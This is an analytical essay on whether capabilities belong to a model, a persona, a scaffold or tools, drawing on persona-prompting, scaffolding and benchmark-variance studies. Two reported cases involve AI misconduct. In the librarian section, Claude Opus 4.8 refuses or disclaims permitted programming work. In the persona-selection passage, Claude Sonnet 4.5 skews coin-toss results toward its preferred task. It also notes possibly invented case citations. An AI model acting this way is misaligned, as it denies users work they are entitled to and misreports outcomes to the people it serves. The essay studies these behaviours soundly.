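| Would another user have it? | Yes, in the same product | Only with access to the same documents | Usually not |
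| Does the model control it? | It chooses when to call and what to enter | At most it chooses the query | It writes the notes, but others may edit them |
| What gets the credit? | The calculator for the product, the model for the request | The store for the facts, the search for finding them, the model for using them | Depends on who worked out what the notes contain |

Clark and Chalmers make trust a condition for belief, but it isn't one of the tests. A model that checks retrieved passages against one another accepts them less automatically than a model that uses them unchecked. Under the trust condition, the store would count less clearly as part of the model that checks, even though that model would probably answer more reliably.

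Credit is the easiest of the five to test by experiment. A tester can vary the model and the aid one at a time. If every model answers the contract questions correctly with the store and none does without it, the store explains the success better than any difference between the models. This still doesn't make the store part of any model, because separate things can share credit, as a pianist and a piano maker do.

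The calculator is portable and available to other users, but it is so easily replaced that there is little reason to count any particular one as part of the model. "The product can multiply" is accurate even if the company switches to a different calculator. A retrieval store supports a narrower claim, such as "this company's assistant can answer questions about its contracts", which shouldn't be extended to another customer using the same model.

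The memory file is the closest to Otto's notebook, since the model wrote the notes and the scaffold supplies them whenever the model starts work. The file is more naturally part of a long-running agent, meaning one model with one scaffold and one history, than part of the weights, because the same weights may serve many users with different files.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask what kind of AI could be a person in the political sense. Their answer depends on two capacities from the philosopher John Rawls, one for a sense of justice and one for a conception of the good. People exercise these capacities over a whole life, while an instance of a model may run for only a few minutes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore don't consider bare models as candidates, and assume that a scaffold would have to supply memory and stable commitments. They don't think current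 agents qualify.

The point about time applies to simpler abilities as well as to personhood. An assistant that follows a preference its user mentioned a month ago needs some record of that conversation. The weights don't contain that record, so whatever has the ability to remember the preference must include more than the weights.

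## Does telling a model it is an expert change what it can do?

A persona prompt such as "You are an expert in numeracy" gives a model almost no new information, unlike a database or a memory file. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have recommended such prompts, and several research groups have compared models' scores with and without them.

### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, a report from the Wharton business school, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65%. They also used 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts told the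 model it was a "world-class expert" in a field, which might or might not be the question's field. Others told it that it was a layperson, a young child or a "4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline on any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score rose with all five expert personas, including by 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert (interval 3.3 to 14.8). But Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nothing from experts, and its one significant gain on GPQA Diamond, of 9.8 points, came from the young child persona. With dozens of comparisons, a few such results would turn up by chance. The baseline system prompt was also slightly flattering,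 since it called the model "a very intelligent assistant".

Personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy. All three such personas lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine. When told it was an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 tries per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

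Expert personas did somewhat better in *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on 27 tasks. The personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The clearest gains came from narrow personas that Gemma 2 wrote for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation. Such a persona also hints at the question's topic, which may explain some of the gain.

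Giving a model an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered its score on average, and by almost 30 points in the worst case. The worst-case figure is extreme partly because it reflects only the most harmful of twelve names or six colours.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six models, mostly versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama with seven or eight billion weights. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, short expert personas lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and long ones lowered it to 66.3%. But on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts meant to get round safety training, a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%.

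Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but poor recall can't easily explain all of their results. With a matching expert persona, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% or so expected from guessing on four-option questions. A drop that large suggests the prompt also disrupted how the model gave its answers.

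Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a persona makes an explanation better. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers from 1 to 5. When software chose a suitable role for each question, the grade for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while the grade for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed. Roles made answers slightly better when the question asked for advice and slightly worse when it asked for an explanation. The answers with roles were longer and used more specialist terms, which a model grading them could mistake for depth.

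### The librarian who wouldn't program

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were then their companies' flagships. Each model did 12 programming tasks five times under each of four system prompts. The personas were biographies several paragraphs long, and the score was the share of automatic tests the code passed.

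| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Thorough engineer | 86.9% | 95.7% |
| Minimalist engineer | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Research librarian | 67.1% | 94.5% |

Neither engineer persona raised the score, though there was little room for improvement. Salomon and colleagues included the librarian only as a control, and her biography didn't mention programming. Yet 55 of Opus's 60 replies as the librarian included a disclaimer such as "a research librarian, not a software developer", and 12 contained no code. GPT-5.5 never did either.

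Harding and Sharadin would discard refusals before judging what a model can do. If the 12 replies without code all scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 84%, so refusals account for roughly two-thirds of the drop from 92%, and lower scores on the replies with code account for the rest. Salomon and colleagues noticed the refusals only when they read the replies, so confirming the pattern would take a new test designed to look for it.

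### Why a persona can hurt more than it helps

A simplified calculation shows why the effects are so lopsided. Suppose a model sometimes answers four-option questions as a well-informed speaker, who gets 80% right, and sometimes as an ignorant one, who guesses and gets 25%. If it answers as the well-informed speaker 95% of the time, its score is

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 25% ≈ 77%.

An expert persona can at best remove the ignorant speaker, which raises the score to 80%. A toddler persona that cuts the well-informed speaker's share to 40% lowers the score to 47%. No persona can raise the score above 80%, because the prompt adds nothing to what the weights already contain.

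Training explains why a model usually writes as a well-informed speaker without being told to. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may be able to write good code but often writes bad code, because bad code is a likely continuation of many documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, describes the view that later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. If so, an expert persona may once have helped draw out abilities that training now draws out by default. Lennart Meincke, who worked on the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out.

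*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Personas raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on questions about Igbo culture by an average of 1.6 points. AfriqueQwen 14B scored 93.2% without a persona and lost five or six points with each of the ten personas it was given. The paper suggests that a persona can prompt a model to answer more carefully but can't supply cultural knowledge that the model lacks.

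The calculation leaves out harm unrelated to playing someone ignorant. For example, giving a persona a favourite colour can lower a model's score. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the activity of neurons associated with personality traits instead of using persona prompts, in models with up to 14 billion weights. In the four models they compared, both the high and the low setting of every trait lowered scores on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Since raising and lowering a trait such as extraversion both hurt, the interference itself is probably a large part of the cause. The effects on reasoning problems nearly vanished in the largest model.

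### Can a model playing a toddler still do physics?

A model prompted to play a toddler may get physics questions wrong, but it answers them as well as before once the prompt is removed. It therefore keeps its general ability to answer them, though what happens during the role-play remains an open question.

The model may have switched tasks. If it is producing what a toddler would say, a wrong answer is a success, and Harding and Sharadin wouldn't count it as a failed attempt at physics. Alternatively, the model may still be trying to answer correctly, but the role hinders it because a toddler wouldn't write out a page of algebra. Written steps can matter as much as they did for GPT-5's multiplication, so a persona that discourages them could leave the model unable to find the answer in that conversation.

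The pattern of errors can help tell these apart. A real toddler would guess and get about a quarter of four-option questions right. A model that scored far below that would have to be identifying the right answers to avoid them. A model that scored far above it would still be using knowledge the character shouldn't have.

The second pattern seems to be common. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried personas at six levels of education, from uneducated to graduate, and found that each step up raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. That is only about 3.5 points from bottom to top. Real people with such different educations would surely differ far more on tests of mathematics and science. The models mostly kept their own knowledge when playing people who wouldn't have it.

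A tester could also ask the model to step out of the role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers told the model it was an engineer, then asked whether it was a language model. It said it was both, so the prompt alone had not stopped it from identifying itself as a language model. When the researchers altered its internal activity to move it away from its usual assistant character, it denied being one. A tester could similarly ask the model playing the toddler for its best answer out of character, with room for written steps. If the model then gave the right answer at once, it had been withholding that answer while in the role.

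### The character as what has the ability

*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), gives a reason to be cautious about crediting the character that seems to be answering, whether that is "the toddler" or Claude. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that claims to have thought of one hasn't settled on anything and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. Shanahan and colleagues think of a chatbot as keeping many possible characters open in the same way, so there may be no single character to credit.

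According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the model to an author. An author whose character claims that water boils at 50°C may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may believe the claim too. Similarly, a model simulating a toddler may give wrong answers because they fit the character. When an AI assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the underlying model probably doesn't have the right answer either.

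Authors can write characters who know less than they do, but not characters who reliably know more. The experiments fit this limit well. The limit implies that a persona can lack an ability that the model has, but shouldn't have one that the model lacks unless something outside the model helps.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the model only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. At the other, the model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, so tests of the Assistant could miss some of what the model can do.

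One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant and the model are hard to separate. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation in which a coin toss would decide between a task Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically favoured neither. The Assistant's preferences apparently influenced what the model wrote as the user.

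David Chalmers, co-author of *The Extended Mind*, proposes another candidate in the Simons Foundation talk abstract *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. Similarly, an online shopping cart remains the same cart even if several computers handle it in turn. In a debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers also claims that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than playing it. Jack Lindsey asked in reply whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript is then realising Kennedy.

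In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the user helps create the character too, much as Dungeons & Dragons players sustain each other's characters by reacting to them. If this is right, a claim about what a character can do may also have to specify who is talking to it.

### What would show that an ability is the character's own

Three findings together would make a good case for crediting a character:

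- The ability appears with the character and disappears without it, even when a prompt with no character contains the same hints and instructions.
- The failures without the character are real attempts, not refusals or deliberate mistakes.
- Other models gain the ability when they play the same character.

The experiments so far mostly suggest the opposite. Opus was reluctant to program when playing the librarian, but GPT-5.5 was not, although it was given the same biography. Hu and colleagues trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5-7B to reproduce the better answers that personas had produced, without the persona prompts, and to switch on only for questions where it was likely to help. The model's overall score rose from 71.8 to 73.5, and its MMLU score stayed the same. Because the model improved without any mention of a persona, the persona seems to have been only a way to elicit the better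 answers.

It is easier to credit a character with a habit than with a capability. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training had included no sample German responses from Pangolin. Responding in German is Pangolin's habit, but the model could presumably write German already, and any other character could use that ability.

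Recognising one's own writing is a more promising candidate for an ability that belongs to the character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some models can do this after assistant training, while base models can't. The paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant's writing, and tests the interpretation by giving a model other personas and asking which texts each would claim. The comparison with base models can't show on its own that the ability belongs to the character, because assistant training also changes the weights. Stronger evidence would be a model that, with the same weights, recognised its own writing when playing the Assistant but failed when playing other characters, even when it was trying to succeed.

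For abilities that depend on what has happened in a conversation, Chalmers's virtual entity is a better candidate than either the character or the model. For example, a chatbot playing twenty questions can stick to one object for the whole game if it first writes the object in notes that the user can't see. In another conversation, the same model with the same persona couldn't stick to that object, because it wouldn't have the notes.

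## What can a scaffold add that the model alone lacks?

A persona prompt adds almost nothing to what a model's weights contain. A scaffold can add more, because it runs the model many times, keeps the answers and uses them to choose the next call. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) proved that this can solve some problems that the model alone cannot, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true.

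### Finding a path one edge at a time

Their example is a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way edges. The problem is to decide whether a chain of edges leads from one given point to another. One such graph has six points, A to F, and the edges A→B, A→C, C→D, D→B, E→F and F→D. Does a path lead from A to F?

Here the model only answers questions such as "is there an edge from A to B?", each of which takes one lookup in a table of edges. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached, and in each round it queries the model about every possible edge from a newly reached point to an unreached one.

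| Round | Edges queried | Edges found | Points reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From A to B, C, D, E and F | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | From B and C to D, E and F | C→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | From D to E and F | None | A, B, C, D |

Round 3 adds no points, so the scaffold stops after 13 questions. F is not on the list, so there is no path from A to F. On any graph with *N* points, the same procedure gives the right answer in at most *N*² questions.

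A model without the scaffold has to decide from the whole graph at once. It has a fixed number of layers, while a path can be as long as the graph allows. This alone doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, because a shortcut might avoid following paths step by step. Gai and colleagues rule out such a shortcut by combining two older results with the conjecture.

Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a simple type of circuit can compute anything that a Transformer computes in one pass, provided the Transformer has a fixed number of layers and polynomial size (its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, and their gates do little more than check whether enough of their inputs are on. The problems they can solve form a class called TC⁰.

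The other result concerns NL, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory if it may make lucky guesses. Very simple circuits can translate any problem in NL into a question about paths in a graph, so a TC⁰ circuit that decided every path question would solve every problem in NL. The conjecture NL ⊄ TC⁰ is that TC⁰ circuits can't solve them all. If it is true, no model of the kind described can answer path questions correctly for all graphs.

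Letting the model write a short chain of thought doesn't help. If the input is about 1,000 bits long and the model may write ten tokens, each one of two symbols, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can check them all in parallel with two extra layers. As long as the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the number of chains stays polynomial and the model still can't solve the problem. With 1,000 tokens there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, too many for this argument to work.

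The theorem therefore does not limit models that reason at length, as most leading models now do. A model that can write enough text could run the search itself and keep the list of points in its own output. In this example, the scaffold supplies a long series of dependent steps, somewhere to record them, and the search method. The search would work just as well if the table of edges replaced the model.

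### Training a model on the scaffold's transcripts

If a scaffold contributes a procedure, a model might learn that procedure and no longer need the scaffold. Gai and colleagues tried this with competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights. In their largest scaffold, the model wrote 64 solutions in separate calls. In each of 16 more calls, it read four of those solutions and wrote a new one. It did the same with the 16 new solutions in four calls, then wrote the final answer in a last call. Unlike a vote among copies, this can produce a solution that isn't among the first 64.

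With these 85 calls, the system got 43.6% of problems right, compared with about 31% for a single attempt. Gai and colleagues then used transcripts of successful runs to train the same model to write out the whole process in one go, but its accuracy levelled off near 36%. Adjusting more of its weights during training made little difference, but a student model with four billion weights scored higher than the small model with its scaffold.

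The theorem doesn't directly explain this gap, because the student wrote long transcripts rather than a few tokens. The larger student was probably also better at mathematics to begin with, so its success doesn't show that it learned the scaffold's method.

Their experiments with tiny models are easier to interpret. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, a search program that used a model with 0.68 million weights to suggest moves solved 98% to 99% of puzzles. Student models of the same size, trained on records of the search, did no better than the original model alone, however many records they trained on. Larger students narrowed the gap with the scaffolded system from 65 percentage points to 13, but none closed it. The largest students outperformed a different scaffolded system, which backtracked whenever a move made success less likely.

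### When code answers for the model

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models, called builders, write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Each builder received 195 sample questions with answers and could write any program around GPT-5.4-mini. Qian and colleagues then ran each finished program on 3,900 questions.

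By itself, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.49 across the four tests. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, raised that to 0.91, and the average over 57 scaffolds was 0.76. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.62 without a scaffold.

Much of the improvement came from moving the reasoning into ordinary code. Most questions in BigToM, one of the tests, depend on whether a character saw something change. Suppose a story says that someone swapped the milk in Noor's jug while she was out of the room. A program can search the text for whether she saw the swap and choose the answer accordingly, without calling a language model. On average, code answered about 94% of the BigToM questions in the runs that recorded this. It answered only about 36% in MuMA-ToM, where the evidence is often in free-form dialogue.

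Scaffolds that relied less on GPT-5.4-mini tended to score higher. In the run that reached 0.91, code answered 86% of the questions. In a run built by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered 100% of them, after rounding, and the score was still 0.88. Calling that GPT-5.4-mini's score would be misleading, because the model contributed essentially nothing.

The capability could belong to the small model, the code or the model that wrote the code, but in the Opus run only the code was running when the questions arrived. What the code can do may be narrow. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying requires the output to stay the same when only the wording changes, and a program written around one test's phrasing could easily fail that. It is therefore safer to claim that the program can answer BigToM questions than that it has a theory of mind.

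The builder deserves credit for working out a method from a few examples, but not for performing the task, because the program runs without it once written. This distinction matters when the task changes, because the builder, unlike the old program, could write a new one.

GPT-5.4-mini also built its own scaffolds in some runs, and they raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22. The model could apparently write code to answer questions that it often got wrong when answering directly. In this case it is reasonable to credit the model with more capability than its unscaffolded score indicates, because nothing else supplied the method.

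### What training can absorb

Training can also build into a model some of what a scaffold adds. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce without a scaffold what it did with one. In one task, the model named the criminal charge that fit a case description. The scaffold retrieved similar past cases, had the model draft an answer, retrieved five cases that supported the draft and five with other charges, then prompted it for a final answer. A second task used the same scaffold to classify chemical reactions.

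| Setup | Criminal charges (F1 score) | Chemical reactions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3 | 30.1% |
| Original model with scaffold | 60.2 | 79.0% |
| Trained model | 69.5 | 90.8% |
| Trained model with scaffold | 68.4 | 83.6% |

Putting the scaffold back after training lowered both scores. In one example that Zhao and colleagues examined, the trained model was already comparing possible charges, and the retrieved cases led it towards an obvious but wrong one.

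Not all of the improvement came from the scaffold. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers, reached 90.0% on the chemical reactions without one. The scaffold had a more distinctive effect on the model's reasoning. By the end of training, 97.5% of its sampled answers about criminal charges cited a past case, although the prompt no longer contained any, compared with at most 7% under ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the form of the scaffold's reasoning and not the stored cases. If so, some of the cases it cited may have been invented, which would be a serious fault in a legal assistant even if it named the right charge.

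Two differences between the experiments probably explain the apparent conflict between this result and the failure of Gai and colleagues' same-size students. Zhao and colleagues' scaffolds made only two model calls per question, while the scaffold that was hardest to copy in Gai and colleagues' experiment made 85. Gai and colleagues' student also recovered most of the gain when the trees of calls were small. Zhao and colleagues' training also drew on information from outside the model's own scaffolded attempts. For mathematics problems, a planner saw the reference solution and wrote a plan for the model to follow.

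Some of what a scaffold adds can't be trained into a model's weights. A model can learn to check its work, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it can't absorb live access to an outside source. For example, a model trained on last year's share prices still has to look up today's.

Training can also tie a model to a particular scaffold. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models with three billion and seven billion weights on household tasks in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. A sparse scaffold gave one line about each tool, while a rich one described the tools fully and, at every step, listed the tools that would work and the object the agent was carrying. Adding the rich scaffold only after training in the sparse one recovered little of the benefit of training in the rich one from the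 start. The largest shortfall was 22.5 points.

Kim and colleagues then kept the tasks the same but renamed the 13 tools and merged them into five. One seven-billion-weight model trained in the sparse scaffold fell to 2.7%, below the 13.5% it scored before any training. Another, trained with a different algorithm, got the format wrong in 81% of its tool calls, often by inventing plausible names such as "GoToLocation". The same model trained in the rich scaffold fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%. Someone who saw only the 2.7% might conclude that the model couldn't do household tasks, when the tools no longer matched the ones it had been trained to use.

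### How much scaffolding strong models need

As models improve, they take over work that scaffolds used to do. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared scaffolds on machine-learning engineering tasks from public data-science competitions. In their own scaffold, the model worked in one long session where it could read and write files, run commands and use a few small tools, and it was reminded to continue whenever it stopped. They compared this with four published scaffolds that added machinery such as search trees over possible solutions or teams of agents. Every scaffold had the same hardware and 24 hours for each task.

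With GLM 5.2, the plain session earned a medal in 62.5% of 30 competitions, and the best published scaffold earned one in 47.1%. None of the four scaffolds significantly outperformed the plain session with any of the strongest models. Adding sub-agents or running three sessions in parallel did not significantly improve results either, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit. Brilliantov and colleagues read the records and found that the model organised the search itself, typically by building one general program and then refining it, reusing its earlier work.

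The smaller Gemma 4 31B did better on average with one of the elaborate scaffolds, but the difference was within the margin of error. In other work, weaker models do seem to benefit more. In *HarnessX* (2026), the Darwin Agent Team reports that automatically improved scaffolds raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on household tasks by 44.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 11.2. Training the model alongside the scaffold added 4.7 points over improving the scaffold alone.

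Even the plain session was a scaffold, because it gave the model access to files and a command line. That access had the largest effect Brilliantov and colleagues measured, larger than that of any search strategy. Strong models need less advice about how to work, but they still need tools and files.

### A scaffold that helps one model and hurts another

A scaffold that makes up for one model's weaknesses may not suit a model with different ones. In *Reinforcement Building*, Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design scaffolds for models that repair security flaws in software. Claude read records of failed attempts, proposed changes, and kept a change only if it raised the success rate on separate tasks.

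The failures it found differed between models. Gemma-4-31B often got stuck, repeating a command 23 times per attempt on average, so its scaffold interrupted it after three repetitions and let it start again with a note to itself. The much smaller Gemma-4-E4B tended to give up after about 16 steps, so its scaffold included a tool that rebuilt the program and checked the repair, and instructions not to finish until the check had passed. Gemma-4-31B's success rate rose from 45.5% to 77.7%, and Gemma-4-E4B's rose from 4.8% to 40.8%.

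Lbath and colleagues also moved scaffolds between models. A scaffold that Muse-Glimmer-30B had built for itself raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Gemma-4-31B gained more, 32.2 points, from the scaffold designed for it. Qian and colleagues also found that scaffolds can lower scores. They had five builders write scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was already strong on two of the four tests, and every builder's scaffolds lowered the model's average score on at least one test.

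A single figure for what a scaffold adds would hide such reversals. Even within one scaffold, each part's contribution is hard to measure. Gemma-4-E4B's scaffold added 36.1 points. Restoring the original instructions reduced that gain by 35.5 points, removing the three tools reduced it by 30.4, and removing two notes on common problems reduced it by 17.8. These losses add up to 83.7 points, more than twice the gain, because the parts depended on one another. For example, an instruction to keep checking a repair helps little if the model can't edit the file reliably.

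### A test by substitution

These experiments suggest a practical test for deciding what has an ability. It consists of three substitutions, each followed by the same tasks as before:

- **Swap the model.** Put a different model in the same scaffold. If the score barely changes, the ability doesn't depend much on the original model.
- **Remove the scaffold.** Give the model the same tools, information and time, but none of the scaffold's instructions or fixed procedure. If the score holds up, the model can supply the procedure itself.
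- **Replace the model's calls with guesses.** Use random answers in the right format. If the score holds up, the model was contributing little or nothing.

Applied to four of the systems above, the test gives different verdicts. Some of the entries are measured and others are predictions.

| System | Swap the model | Remove the scaffold | Use guesses | What seems to have the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
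| Path search | No change, if the new model can look up edges | Fails on some graphs, if the conjecture holds and reasoning is short | Should fail | The search procedure with any reliable lookup |
| Theory-of-mind program that answered 100% by code | Should not change | Falls from 0.88 to 0.49 | Should not change | The code |
| Plain session for machine-learning engineering | Large changes between strong and weak models | Little left to remove except the tools | Should fail | The model, given a computer |
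| Gemma-4-31B with its own repair scaffold | Uncertain, since scaffolds transfer poorly | Falls from 77.7% to 45.5% | Should fail | The model and scaffold together |

The path search shows why no single substitution is enough. Any other model that could read the table would do equally well, so the search needs correct answers to easy questions, wherever they come from. Replacing the model's answers with guesses would ruin the search, and that result alone might suggest that the model was doing the hard part.

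Removing a scaffold is the hardest of the three to do fairly. A tester who takes away both the instructions and the model's command-line access can't tell which mattered. The time and the number of tokens should also stay the same, or the comparison partly measures how long the model was allowed to work.

A model trained inside one scaffold may do badly at first with any other. Kim and colleagues took a model trained in the sparse scaffold and trained it further in the rich one, using a fifth of the original training budget. Its score rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points short of a model trained in the rich scaffold throughout. A low score straight after a swap may therefore show only that the model hasn't adapted yet, so a fair test would allow some retraining before anyone attributed the ability to the scaffold.

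## How much of a test score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold?

Swapping the model or removing the scaffold shows what a single system depends on. Researchers can also run many models in many scaffolds and calculate what fraction of the variance in scores is associated with the choice of model and what fraction with the choice of scaffold. Each fraction is called that factor's variance share.

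Published estimates differ widely, mostly because the studies included different models and scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds and found that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) attributed 81% of the variance in ability on a coding benchmark to the model and 14% to the scaffold. On scientific tasks, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributed 1.5% to the scaffold.

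### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The minimal scaffold kept every step in the prompt and never retried a failed tool call. The improved scaffold summarised older steps and retried failed calls. The full scaffold also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

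| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The models' averages are within two points of each other, while the scaffolds' averages are up to ten points apart. To turn this into shares, take each score's distance from the overall average of 58.1 and split it into three parts. GPT-5.4 in the full scaffold scored 5.4 points above that average:

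- 0.9 points go with the model, because GPT-5.4 averaged 59.0.
- 5.1 points go with the scaffold, because the full scaffold averaged 63.2.
- The remaining −0.6 points are specific to this pairing, or noise.

Squaring each part and adding the squares over all nine cells gives 5.1 for the model, 150.1 for the scaffold and 16.3 for the remainder, or about 3%, 88% and 9% of the total.

The figure of 7.8 comes from the same numbers. Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance across scaffolds separately for each model, and the variance across models separately for each scaffold. Both variances include the remainder, so their ratio is (150.1 + 16.3) / (5.1 + 16.3) ≈ 7.8. Without the remainder, the ratio would be about 30.

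The two runs in each cell differed by at most one point, so rerun noise probably explains little of the remainder. The ranking of the models is less certain. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals out of nine possible, where a reversal means that two models swap places between two scaffolds. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs.

### Adding a weak model

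Suppose a fourth, much weaker model scores 15, 20 and 25 in the three scaffolds. The nine original scores stay the same, and the full scaffold still beats the minimal one by ten points on average. But the model's share rises from 3% to 94%, and the variance between models becomes about 15 times the variance between scaffolds.

A variance share therefore describes the particular models and scaffolds in a study. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) because their claim is only about models of comparable ability. They also chose scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, and they don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal. Their result suggests that someone choosing among nearly equal models may gain more by improving the scaffold than by switching models. It doesn't show that a good scaffold would let a much weaker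 model catch up.

The same shift can occur in real data. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Changing the scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and that of Inkling, the weakest of the three, by 7.5. The table applies the calculation above to these scores, with and without Inkling.

| Scores included | Model | Scaffold | Pairing and noise |
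|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' three models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| The same, plus the hypothetical weak model | 94% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Dan and colleagues' three models | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| The same, without Inkling | 33% | 17% | 50% |

Dan and colleagues themselves report much smaller shares, 2.65% for the model and 0.29% for the scaffold. They divided up the variance in whether each single attempt succeeded, so most of it came from differences between tasks (31.7%) or was unexplained (65.0%). The model's share was still about nine times the scaffold's. The scaffold mattered more for token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

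### Similar scaffolds and scaffolds that do everything

The 1.5% from Ríos-García and colleagues also depends on what they compared. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. They measured each model's reasoning ability in each domain with separate quizzes. That ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the task's domain and breadth accounted for 30.1%.

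The models differed widely in reasoning ability, with the strongest and weakest more than five standard units apart in one domain. But the two scaffolds were much alike. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as ordinary text, and in the other it made the calls in a structured format. Both offered the same tools, which Ríos-García and colleagues count as part of the task environment, so access to tools couldn't add to the scaffold's share.

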